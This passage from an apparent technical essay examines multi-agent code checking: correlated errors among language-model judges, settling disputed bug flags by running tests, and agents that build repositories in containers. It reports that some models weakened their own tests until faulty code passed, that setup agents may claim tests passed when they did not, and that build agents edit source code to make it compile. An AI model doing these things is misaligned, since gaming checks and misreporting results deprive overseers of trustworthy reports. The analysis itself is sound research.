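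The agents agreed on a verdict of "DO NOT FILE", reasoning that triggering the flaw took at least 174 MB of data, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Another agent was then asked to search instead for combinations of dimensions that would trigger the flaw with less data, and it found one that needed only 4.8 KB. Agarwal credits this agent with rescuing the flag in one passage and credits a human override in another. Both seem to have been necessary, since the pipeline had no step for reopening a rejected flag.

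The agents' objection assumed a minimum size that nobody had established. A short search could have tested this assumption, but Stage C only receives flags that have already passed two rounds of argument. The compulsory test therefore protects against false alarms but can't rescue a genuine flag that agents reject earlier. The mistake can also be repeated, because Agarwal tells later checkers which kinds of flag earlier agents rejected so that they can avoid raising them.

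*lcms2 <= 2.18 CubeSize() integer overflow* (Agarwal, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had raised the defect's severity score from 4.0 to 7.5 out of 10. The pipeline's agents had lowered the severity of eight of the nine flags they reassessed. Agents told to attack a claim would tend to do this, and Agarwal reports no independent check that the lower scores were more accurate.

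The project closed the report without discussion, and its maintainer later announced that he would delete security advisories unread because so many were spam, as a poster named sam noted on the same list.

### Why a second opinion is worth less than it seems

Language models' errors are correlated. If they were independent, ten reviewers would be very unlikely to make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

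This makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and one being wrong on a question makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong. If they pick wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is wrong 2% of the time. If they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that rises to 3.6%.

The effect is larger if the models also tend to fail on the same questions. This is what matters for a disputed flag, which is either genuine or false, so two agents that are both wrong always agree. If each is wrong on a share *p* of flags and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong on a share

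*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *ρ* for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to choose the better of two responses. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Putting those figures into the formula gives the value of a second opinion:

| | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
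|---|---|
| One model alone | 8% |
| Two models that agree, with independent errors | 0.8% |
| Two models that agree, with a correlation of 0.56 | 5.1% |

Given the measured correlation between the two models' errors, adding a second model removes only about a third of the risk of a wrong verdict. If their errors were independent, a verdict they agreed on would be ten times as reliable as one model's verdict.

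The same limit applies to larger panels. A standard approximation treats *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and found an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, ten reviewers like those in the OpenSSL case would also be equivalent to about 2.2, and reviewers built on the same model would probably be equivalent to fewer.

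Unanimity should raise confidence somewhat, although Agarwal concludes that it should not do so by itself. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority verdict over all items. That is still far below the 99.99% expected if the judges had erred independently. Some of the shared errors may reflect doubtful labels, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth, even on items where they disagreed widely.

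### How much another model family helps

Agarwal cites the 60% figure as a reason to bring in a different model family, but the study it comes from suggests that the benefit is modest. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a bigger effect, raising the rate by about 14 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Family mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an underlying architecture added 8.

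The newer models tested by Hossain and colleagues show the same pattern. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

Uncorrelated errors aren't enough to make a weak model a good contesting agent. A coin toss's errors are uncorrelated with any model's, but it adds no information. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time on their main dataset, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

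Voting may be the wrong way to use a model from a second family. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify the right answer when most models agreed on a wrong one. When agents dispute a flag in code, however, a test can often show which one is right. A model from another family is then useful for raising an objection that the others missed, even if they would outvote it.

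Agarwal's own results are consistent with this. In the libfuse campaign, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved, and found three bugs they had missed. Additional Claude agents did not catch these bugs, but Agarwal doesn't report how many tried, or whether they had the same brief instructions. Some of Codex's advantage may have come from its fresh start rather than its different training.

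### One operator and a protocol that kept changing

One person with security expertise ran the whole campaign, choosing the targets, revising the prompts and deciding which rejections to overturn. Agarwal states that no agent found a vulnerability on its own, and nobody else has repeated the work.

The choice of target made a large difference. About 15 agents working on libfuse led to two CVEs, while more than 80 working on the Chrome browser led to none. Agarwal also points to the improvement between the two OpenSSL campaigns, but by the second, the operator had more experience, the checkers had better source material and the test was compulsory. Any of these could explain the improvement.

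Agarwal developed the protocol while using it, drawing 56 rules from mistakes in the OpenSSL work. The two libfuse CVEs predate the final four-stage version. Even the "settled" protocol changed during the wolfSSL campaign, when the test that detected its own output led to a new rule.

Agarwal never removed one device while keeping the others, so the study can't show how much each contributes. The rejection rates don't show this either, since Stage A rejects the most flags partly because it comes first and gets all the easy cases. A single agent with a compulsory test might have done nearly as well as the full sequence.

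One trial is closer to automated code generation. Agarwal used a simplified version of the method, with Claude as the coder and GPT-5.4 Codex as the contesting agent, on SWE-bench Verified issues that no published system had solved. It fixed five, all in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. This version had no agents arguing for and against each flag, so the trial mainly tested the combination of a critic from another model family and a test. Patches were also checked against the benchmark's own test system. If the agents could see whether a patch passed and try again, they had an advantage that ordinary submissions lack, and the fixes are weak evidence of the critic's usefulness.

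The largest gap is recall, because Agarwal did not measure how many real defects the agents rejected. Such losses are likely because a single refutation is enough to reject a flag. If each of the two opponents in Stage A wrongly refuted 10% of genuine flags, and they erred independently, the stage would lose 19% of them. Correlated errors would reduce that loss, to 10% if the two always made the same mistakes, but the three opponents in Stage B could then reject more genuine flags.

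Agarwal proposes adding an agent told to confirm a flag whenever the others unanimously reject it, which would have suited the lcms2 case. A simpler way to measure the problem is to test a random sample of rejected flags. The sample would need to be fairly large. If tests of 30 of the 135 rejected flags found none genuine, the true share of genuine flags among the 135 could still be as high as about 10%, or 13 real defects, which is three times the number of CVEs the campaign produced.

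## Deciding a disputed fault by running a test

Ten agents endorsed a report of a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, and one test showed they were wrong. A test can settle such a dispute because a program's output doesn't depend on what any agent believes about the code. But running a program shows only what it does. Someone also has to specify what it should do, and when a language model does this, the test can be as wrong as the disputed error report.

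### Attacking a program with inputs

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *DebateCoder*, had two models solve the same programming problem and attack each other's programs with test inputs instead of prose. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Each acts as coder and as checker of its rival:

1. Each model writes a program.
2. Each model corrects its program using the sample tests that come with the problem, which include trusted answers.
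3. Each model compares the rival's program with its own and writes one input that it expects to make the rival fail. The system tries this input on the attacker's own program first, and asks for a new one if that program reports an error.
4. A Python interpreter runs the programs on these inputs, and the results go into a growing pool.
5. Each model looks at both programs and both outputs, works out why they differ, and revises its own program. Chen and colleagues call this *contrastive analysis*.

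Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to ten rounds. In one task, the program had to find the longest strictly increasing sequence that a player could build by taking numbers from either end of a list. One model attacked a program with the list 2, 1, 1, 2. According to the analysis that followed, that program mishandled repeated numbers. The final program passed most but not all of the tests.

An attack is an input with no expected output. If the two programs print different answers, at least one is usually wrong, but the run doesn't show which. The models have to decide that by reading, so they are still debating the code, though with better evidence. If both programs contain the same mistake, their outputs agree and nobody notices it. The prompts also describe the rival's program as "imperfect" before the model has found a fault in it, much like the prompts that made checkers reject more correct code.

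The stopping rule hides some of these weaknesses. After each round, the system runs both programs on half of the benchmark's tests. It reserves the other half for measuring the final result. The debate ends early if both programs pass every test in the first half or their scores keep falling. The system keeps revisions that raise the score. Trusted tests therefore limit the damage from a misleading attack, and a team without such tests would lose that protection.

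The table shows the percentage of problems solved by each model alone, by the best of eight rival methods, and by DebateCoder. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems.

| Problems | Claude: alone / best rival / DebateCoder | GPT-4o mini: alone / best rival / DebateCoder |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 45 / 57 / 57 | 29 / 45 / 45 |
| APPS, interview | 42 / 55 / 55 | 29 / 43 / 43 |
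| APPS, competition | 33 / 39 / 41 | 16 / 20 / 20 |
| CodeContests, basic | 38 / 53 / 56 | 18 / 32 / 39 |
| CodeContests, advanced | 26 / 44 / 47 | 13 / 25 / 25 |

DebateCoder tied with the best rival in six of the ten comparisons and led by 2 to 7 points in the other four. No single rival did as well across all ten, but each score is the best of at least three runs, so small leads are hard to interpret.

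Much of the gain came before the debate began. On the introductory APPS problems, the average share of tests that Claude's programs passed rose from 64.6% to 72.6% after corrections based on the sample tests, to 78.2% after one round of attacks and to 79.3% after five more. GPT-4o mini gained 4.8 points from the sample tests and 8.6 from the first round of attacks. It also received a stronger model's program for the first time in that round, so it may have gained partly by copying. Scores fell when Chen and colleagues replaced the test inputs with written analysis, which suggests that the inputs also contributed.

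### Running the code instead of imagining it

*SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) addresses the problem of a missing expected output. It starts from CodeSIM, an earlier system in which a model checks a program by tracing its execution in text. The model can hallucinate this trace. In one example, a model traced a faulty program for rotating a list and reported the correct output, `[2, 3, 1]`, but the program returned `[3, 1, 2]`.

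Settling a dispute by running the program requires a test, and models often get the test's expected answer wrong. When CodeSIM's developers added model-written tests with exact answers, performance fell by 9.3 points. SolidCoder's tests therefore check properties of the output. For a sorting program, a test can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, without anyone working out the sorted list in advance.

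SolidCoder asks the coder for three inputs that could break a naive solution before asking for a plan and a program. The model first checks the program by tracing it in text, which takes little compute. Then, acting as a hostile tester, it writes a script that runs the program on a difficult input and checks a property. SolidCoder prompts the model again to judge whether the test is valid, then runs the test with a five-second limit and no network access. If the program fails, the coder changes it, and the system adds the test to a collection that every later version must pass.

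Lee and Huang tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and two 2025 models, GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by CodeSIM, followed by the percentage solved by SolidCoder.

| Model | HumanEval | CodeContests | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 / 95.7 | 72.7 / 77.0 | 23.3 / 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 / 98.2 | 87.9 / 92.1 | 39.3 / 40.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.6 / 97.6 | 95.2 / 98.2 | 41.3 / 42.0 |

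The CodeContests gains are 7, 7 and 5 problems out of 165. At the 12% flip rate used earlier for LiveCodeBench, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 problems. Chance could explain any one of these gains, but probably not all three. SolidCoder also used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as CodeSIM on these problems, and Lee and Huang did not test CodeSIM with the same token budget.

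### An ablation that doesn't add up

To measure what each part contributes, Lee and Huang removed one at a time and tested GPT-4o on CodeContests again.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SolidCoder | 77.0% |
| Without keeping failed tests | 70.3% |
| Without real execution | 69.1% |
| Without property checks (crashes only) | 65.4% |
| Without the trace in text | 64.0% |
| Without listing difficult inputs first | 53.3% |
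| CodeSIM | 72.7% |
| One attempt by GPT-4o | 42.4% |

Lee and Huang conclude that listing difficult inputs matters most, that actually running the code catches errors that better planning can't, and that the contributions are nearly additive. The figures don't support the last conclusion, because the five drops total 62.9 points, while the full system scores only 34.6 points above a single attempt.

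Every reduced version also scored below CodeSIM, which has no list of difficult inputs, hostile tests or collection of failed tests. So at least one of SolidCoder's additions must lower the score when another is missing. Wrong tests could be the reason, since a coder that has to pass them may break a working program, but Lee and Huang don't report how many tests were wrong. The 7.9-point drop therefore doesn't reliably measure how much real execution adds.

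Their fully documented run shows how a wrong idea can pass the validity check. The function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The hostile tester tried the list 1.0, NaN, 3.0, where NaN ("not a number") is the value Python uses for an undefined result. The specification doesn't mention NaN. The tester expected `False`, claiming that any list containing NaN should give `False`. The test was approved under the judging prompt, and the program passed it.

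That rule is wrong. In the list 1.0, NaN, 1.1, two numbers are only 0.1 apart, so with a threshold of 0.5, a function that accepts such lists should return `True`. The program returns `False` because it sorts the list and compares only neighbours, and NaN stays between the two numbers. The test did not cover a list like this one, and the same model had written both the program and the test and approved the result.

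A wrong test does more damage when the program fails it. The coder changes correct code, and the test stays in the collection, so every later version must satisfy a false requirement. SolidCoder also runs the program and the test as one script and records any error as a crash, so a misspelt name in the test looks like a fault in the program. The coder cannot contest either result.

### How often the test is the faulty part

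Generated tests often expect the wrong result, though estimates vary widely. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), about half of the generated tests failed, probably mostly for this reason. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) attributes only 623 failures among 14,320 generated tests (about 4%) to wrong expectations.

A test can also be too lenient. A model that writes a test from faulty code tends to record the faulty output as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which this tendency lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Tests that a coder bases on its own program are therefore weak evidence in that program's defense.

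Newer models still write many wrong tests. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write tests for ten established programs, including PyTorch and PostgreSQL. The tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two researchers examined 30 and found that 9 came from real faults, so the share of failures caused by real faults could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. That share would probably be higher for new code.

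Even people disagree about what a failed test means. When reviewers assessed a sample of reported bugs in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), their initial agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They eventually judged 56% of the sample to be valid.

Tests written by people can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers audited 138 problems a model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found that in 35.5% of them the tests required implementation details the task description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, partly for the same reason. Such tests were written to check one particular change, so they can reject a different change that is equally correct.

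### Testing one sentence of a specification

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, measured how well coding agents turn a written requirement into a test. Each of the 291 tasks, which come from 13 Python projects, gives the agent one requirement, the project's code and an implementation. The agent writes test inputs and checks that should work on any valid input. The benchmark then runs the checks on:

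- the correct implementation;
- a faulty version that breaks the requirement but passes the project's own tests; and
- one or more variants that satisfy the requirement but differ elsewhere.

Zhong and colleagues call the checks *faithful* if they reject the faulty version and accept all the others. In a task from astropy, a function had to raise a particular error for any value other than `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object, and the faulty version also accepted numbers. GPT-5.6 wrote faithful checks, which required the error for every kind of value except the three permitted ones and required nothing for those three.

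| Agent and model | Faulty version rejected | Correct version or variant rejected | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Better test inputs would have fixed at most 33% to 42% of the failures, depending on the agent. The rest came from the checks, which were often stricter than the requirement. Zhong and colleagues found that agents tended to copy the behavior of the implementation they were shown.

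However, the middle column overstates the false alarms, because the researchers made each variant by breaking a neighbouring requirement of the same feature. A check that rejects a variant goes beyond the sentence it should test, but the program does have a defect. On a 100-task subset, the agents rejected a correct version or a variant in 12% to 23% of tasks, but rejected the fully correct implementation in only 0% to 15%. Similarly, in a dispute over a flag, a failed test may reveal a real fault other than the one the checker reported.

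### Blaming the test or blaming the code

Zhong and colleagues also ran that subset while showing the agent the faulty implementation. Together, the two runs resemble a disputed flag, where the agent sees faulty code when writing its test if the flag is genuine and sound code if it is false. The following estimate applies the resulting rates to the first section's worked example, which has 18 genuine flags and 24 false alarms.

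| Model | Faulty code rejected | Sound code rejected | Genuine flags left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 78% | 4% | 14.0 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 4% | 5.9 | 1.0 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 15% | 12.1 | 3.6 | 77% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0% | 7.9 | 0 | 100% |

The best auditor that worked only by reading reached 57% in the same example. Tests remove far more false alarms, but if the system withdrew every flag whose test passed, it would also lose between 4 and 12 of the 18 genuine flags. A real dispute should be somewhat easier, because the flag suggests what to test and the benchmark's faults were chosen because existing tests missed them.

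Some tests that correctly reject faulty code would also reject a correct repair. When GPT-5.6 saw the faulty version, its checks rejected that version in 78 of 100 tasks. In 32 of those 78, they also rejected the correct implementation or a variant, which left only 46 tasks with faithful checks. A coder that repaired the fault properly could still fail such a test and then damage its repair in response.

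When an agent's checks rejected the faulty code, the agent had to decide whether the code or the checks were wrong. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed their checks, and often weakened them until the faulty code passed. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always blamed the code, and kept checks that demanded too much. A model that gives the same answer almost every time isn't judging the individual case, so deciding what caused a failed test requires a method that doesn't depend on the opinion of the model that wrote the test.

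### A procedure for a disputed flag

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step guards against an error described above.

1. **State an input and the expected result.** "Fails on edge cases" is not specific enough to test. "For 100 cents and three people, the shares should add up to 100" is.
2. **Find the sentence of the specification that requires that result.** If the specification is silent, look at the function's documentation and at the code that calls it. The expected result must not come from the program in dispute.
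3. **Run the test on the unchanged code in a clean environment.** Use a fresh copy, so that leftover files and half-finished edits can't affect the result. A missing package or a server that is down is not a failure of the program.
4. **Run the same test on a known-good implementation, if one exists.** This could be an established library or a slow version that is simple enough to trust. If the known-good implementation fails, the test is probably wrong. Two good implementations that work differently are better than one.
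5. **Uphold the flag, withdraw it or mark it unresolved.** The contesting agent and the checker can both supply evidence for this decision, but neither should make it alone.

Naziri and colleagues found a fault in the Unix program cronie that illustrates the second step. Its companion tool `cronnext` lists when a scheduled job will run. The test scheduled a job with `*/2` in the day-of-the-week field. The manual allows such steps after an asterisk, so the job should run every second day starting from Sunday, which excludes Monday. The tool listed a run at midnight on Monday, which nobody could identify as a fault without the manual.

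The evidence leads to a ruling as follows.

| Evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The specification requires the result, the disputed code fails, and the known-good implementation passes. | Uphold the flag. |
| The disputed code fails, but nothing requires the expected result. | Withdraw the flag. If the requirement is ambiguous, mark it unresolved. |
| The disputed code and the known-good implementation both fail. | Correct the test and run it again. |
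| The disputed code gives the required result under exactly the conditions that the flag describes. | Withdraw the flag. |
| Nobody could create those conditions, or the run never reached the code in question. | Mark the flag unresolved. |

If no known-good implementation exists, a second model can derive the expected result from the specification without seeing the code or the first answer. This is weaker evidence because models make some of the same mistakes. If the two answers differ, the flag should stay unresolved until someone finds out why.

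### A refuted flag and an unreproduced one

A test run disproves an error report when the checking agent predicted a specific wrong result, the test recreates the stated conditions, and the program gives the right result. The coding agent can then leave the code unchanged, although the program may still fail on other inputs.

A flagged fault that nobody has managed to reproduce may still be real, because the test may have used the wrong input or an earlier check may have stopped the program before it reached the suspect line. SpecGuardBench shows how easily a fault can be missed this way. When Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs known to trigger the faults that GPT-5.6's checks had missed, the same checks caught about two thirds of them.

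A simple precaution is to record which lines the test executes, because a pass is not evidence about a suspect line that never ran. The team can also insert the alleged fault into a known-good copy and see whether the test fails. If it still passes, it can't refute the flag. An unresolved flag should list the inputs and conditions already tried, so that the next agent doesn't repeat them or mistake them for a refutation.

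### Three flags on one short function

The following invented function divides a restaurant bill.

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    """Return one share per person, in whole cents.

    The shares add up to total_cents and differ by at most one cent.
    people is at least 1."""
    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. A checker raises three flags, and the coder disputes all of them:

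- **Lost cent:** `split_bill(100, 3)` returns shares that don't add up to 100.
- **No people:** `split_bill(100, 0)` crashes and should return an empty list.
- **Missing share:** line 12 deletes the last share, so `split_bill(100, 4)` returns only three.

| Flag | What the specification requires | Result of the run | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cent | The shares add up to the total. | `[33, 33, 33]`, which adds up to 99 | Uphold |
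| No people | Nothing, because `people` is at least 1. | Division by zero | Withdraw |
| Missing share | One share per person. | `[25, 25, 25, 25]` | Withdraw |

The lost cent is a genuine fault, but a careless test for it could create a false alarm later. A test that expects exactly `[34, 33, 33]` would wrongly reject `[33, 33, 34]`, which is also correct because the specification doesn't say who pays the extra cent. A trusted version that hands out one cent at a time, starting with the first person, would pass this test and leave the test's mistake hidden. A second correct version that gives spare cents to the last people would fail the test and reveal the mistake. The test should instead check that there are three whole-number shares, that they add up to 100, and that they differ by at most one.

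The crash with zero people is real and easy to repeat, so a system that upholds every flag backed by a failing test would uphold this one. The coder would then add behaviour that nobody asked for. Before withdrawing the flag, someone should check whether other parts of the program ever pass zero. If a booking page does, the fault is in that page, and the checker should raise a new flag there.

The third flag cites a line that doesn't exist, since the function has only seven lines. That disproves the checker's explanation but not the claimed effect, so the effect also has to be tested. In the test, the function returns four shares, which refutes the flag.

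### Faults that tests show poorly

A few successful runs can't settle a report of a race condition, which is a fault that appears only when parts of a program run in certain orders. Suppose two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, each read a counter, add one and write the result back. If both read it before either writes, one addition is lost. If this happens once in 1,000 runs on average, 1,000 independent runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that chance below 5%.

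A better test forces the threads to run in the suspected order. It pauses the first thread after it reads the counter, lets the second finish, and then resumes the first. If the count is wrong and the real program could run in that order, the flag is genuine. If a lock stops the second thread from reading the counter until the first has updated it, the contesting agent can cite the lock to refute the flag.

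Some requirements don't affect a program's output. One SpecGuardBench task comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which requires a function to check for matplotlib before doing anything else. The faulty version makes the same calls in the wrong order and returns the same result, so a test has to record the calls to detect the fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists tests that expect particular function calls among the common sources of false alarms, because such calls are usually an implementation detail. In the scikit-learn task they are part of the requirement, so a ruling on the fault has to rest on the sentence in the specification.

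Running the code does not help when the fault is in a declaration. Another task requires a parameter's declared type to allow `None`. The faulty version declares a narrower type but behaves the same as the correct one, so the dispute is settled by citing the declaration, much as the revised rules of Adversarial Review require.

If the requirement is ambiguous, a test can show what the program does but not what its owner wanted. Nearby code sometimes resolves the ambiguity. In their audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's investigators separated ambiguity that a project's conventions could resolve from truly incomplete descriptions. If every other function in the project gives spare cents to the last person, a checker has some reason to expect the same of `split_bill`, even though its description also allows another choice.

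If the specification doesn't settle the dispute, someone has to ask what behaviour was intended. Becker and colleagues generated tests that passed on the old version of a program and failed on a proposed change. They described the change in behaviour to engineers, rather than sending them the test, and asked whether it was intended. Engineers confirmed 8 faults in 41 cases, 4 of them serious, and needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. An unresolved flag can go to the code's owner in the same form: "With 100 cents and three people, the first person pays the extra cent. Is that intended?" The team should add the answer to the specification so that later checking and contesting agents can cite it.

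## Building repositories in containers with a checking agent

An agent can settle a disputed fault with a test only if the program runs, and getting someone else's project to run is often the hard part. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which coding agents failed to set up a working environment in 65% of cases, before starting the task itself. Several research groups now give this job to dedicated agents. In these systems, the coder mostly writes installation commands instead of program code, and the checker flags environment problems such as a missing package, a compiler error or a test suite that won't start.

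### What counts as a successful build

A successful build installs the project's dependencies (the outside packages it relies on), compiles the code if the language requires it, and leaves the tests able to run. Some tests may still fail, because the project itself may have bugs.

Researchers turn this into a yes-or-no criterion in different ways, and the choice greatly affects the results. Repo2Run, an earlier system for Python projects, accepted a build if Python could import all the test functions. RepoLaunch requires most of the tests to pass. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) also tries commands from the project's documentation. It found that three setup tools reported success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than those found by agents that inspected the finished environments. The widest gap was for EnvBench, where 90% of projects passed a check that reads the code for missing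 imports, but only 38% passed when an agent tried the dependencies inside the environment.

### Why the builds run in containers

A container is an isolated group of programs and files on a host computer. It starts from an image, a saved set of files such as a bare copy of the Ubuntu operating system plus the tools for one programming language. Containers started from the same image begin in the same state, so when a command fails, an agent can rerun it in a new container to find out whether it fails every time.

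Containers also make mistakes easy to undo. Installing one package can replace the versions of several others, and uninstalling it may not bring them back. SetupX therefore saves a snapshot of the container before trying a stored repair, and restores the snapshot if the repair fails. The agent can also go back several snapshots at once, because a repair sometimes seems to work but causes a conflict a few steps later.

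The isolation also protects the host, because building a stranger's project means running its scripts. In *Build-Bench*, Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) advise keeping passwords out of the container and giving it as few privileges as possible.

After an agent has worked in a container, the final build may succeed only because of something a failed attempt left behind. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) describes a system that guards against this by replaying the finished setup from the start in a clean container. Removing the replay lowered the success rate by 0.8, 2.0 and 5.0 points on three benchmarks. These small losses measure the value of a fresh start, not of isolation itself. None of these studies compares building in a container with building directly on the host. Even a clean replay can give a different result a month later, because most builds download packages whose versions change.

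### RepoLaunch, step by step

RepoLaunch divides the work among four agents:

1. A preparation agent reads the project's configuration files and instructions, picks an image for the language, starts a container and copies the project into it.
2. A setup agent, which is the coder here, runs shell commands and searches the web to install the dependencies and compile the code. It then looks for the project's test commands, and if most tests pass, it hands over the container. It may take up to 60 steps on Linux and 90 on Windows.
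3. A verifying agent, the checker, searches the history of commands for one that reports the result of each individual test. It approves the build if most tests pass, including those for the project's core functions.
4. The system saves an approved container as a new image. After a rejection, the verifying agent reports the failure to the setup agent, which tries again until it reaches a fixed limit.
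5. An organising agent cuts the history down to the few commands needed to rebuild the project after a code change. It also writes a program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures.

The third step is meant to catch hallucinated success. A setup agent might report that the tests passed when it had only compiled them, or when its command printed a generic "done" message. The history contains the commands and their output, so the verifying agent can check the claim against them. The setup agent cannot object to a rejection, so the loop is one-way, like the Validator's in the first section.

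The researchers used RepoLaunch, mostly with GPT-5, to prepare coding tasks from real projects. The second column below shows how many builds the verifying agent approved, and the third how many of those the organising agent could process.

| Language or platform | Approved builds | Processed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 402 of 437 (92%) | 383 (95%) |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 439 of 493 (89%) | 405 (92%) |
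| C and C++ | 822 of 997 (82%) | 710 (86%) |
| Java | 396 of 508 (78%) | 372 (94%) |
| Python, older version of the system | 528 of 693 (76%) | – |
| Go | 217 of 300 (72%) | 206 (95%) |
| Rust | 422 of 585 (72%) | 342 (81%) |
| Windows, several languages | 227 of 322 (70%) | 182 (80%) |

In smaller trials, RepoLaunch built 23 of 25 projects for Android and 22 of 25 for embedded devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

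These rates depend on the verifying agent's judgement. A stricter measure comes from 152 tasks whose tests people had already checked. Each task has tests that fail before a known fix and pass after it, and a complete environment should reproduce that change. RepoLaunch built 120 of the projects and reproduced the change in 98 (64% of all tasks). SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, built 95 and reproduced it in 48 (32%). With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share reproduced rose to 84% for RepoLaunch and 53% for SWE-agent.

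### What the human audit covers

People checked 100 builds that the verifying agent had approved and found two incomplete. The organising agent had caught both. With a sample of that size, the true share of approved builds that are incomplete could be between 0.2% and 7%.

RepoLaunch's failure records give a similar figure. When the organising agent failed on an approved Linux build, the cause was a problem left over from the build in 7% to 21% of cases, depending on the language. Applying those shares to the counts in the table gives about 44 of the 2,698 approved Linux builds outside Python, or 1.6%. This estimate is rough because a language model assigned most of the causes and the category includes problems other than an incomplete build.

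The audit doesn't show how often the verifying agent rejects a good build, but the reasons for failure suggest this may be fairly common. Among failed C and C++ builds, 61% had run out of time or memory, often because a single command exceeded the 30-minute limit. Li and colleagues expect that most of these would succeed with more time and memory. In a third of the JavaScript and TypeScript failures, the project had working tests but the agent couldn't work out how to run them. By the standard of the previous section, such builds are unresolved. Recording them as failures is harmless when the aim is to collect tasks and plenty of other projects are available, but in a coding pipeline it could lead a coder to try to repair a sound project.

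Some of the failures came from the projects themselves. RepoLaunch normally has no tool for editing files, because the researchers wanted to preserve the bugs their tasks were about. Adding an editor raised the build rate on the 152 tasks from 78.9% to 84.9%, but a pipeline that is allowed to edit code might change a program's behaviour to get it to compile.

### Checking which files a build produced

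Build-Bench tests agents on building C and C++ projects and judges them by the files they produce. Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues randomly selected 385 GitHub projects with at least 50 stars. Experts managed to build 148 of them and listed the compiled files each should produce. Twelve graduate students spent about 150 hours on this work.

Earlier tools counted a build as complete if it left at least one compiled file. But a build that fails halfway can also leave one, for example when a bundled library compiles before the main program fails. Build-Bench instead reports *strict success', which requires every file on the experts' list, and *flexible success*, which requires at least one. When the model o3-mini wrote all its commands in one go, 63.5% of its builds were complete by the old measure, but only 33.1% were strict successes.

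The lists contain only file names, so a faulty program with the right name would still count. This matters because agents sometimes edit the source code. One project about ten years old used names that a newer version of the image-processing library OpenCV had dropped. The agent replaced them throughout the code, and the project compiled. The edit looks harmless, but Build-Bench would also have accepted a harmful one that compiled.

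The researchers' own system, OSS-Build-Agent, has one agent that writes commands and another that runs them and returns the output. The system can also search the project's documentation and linked websites for instructions, a feature labeled "retrieval" in the table. Each cell gives the strict success rate.

| Model | One attempt, no feedback | Repeated repair | Repeated repair with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
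| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 38.5% | 53.0% |
| o3-mini | 33.1% | 48.0% | 63.1% |
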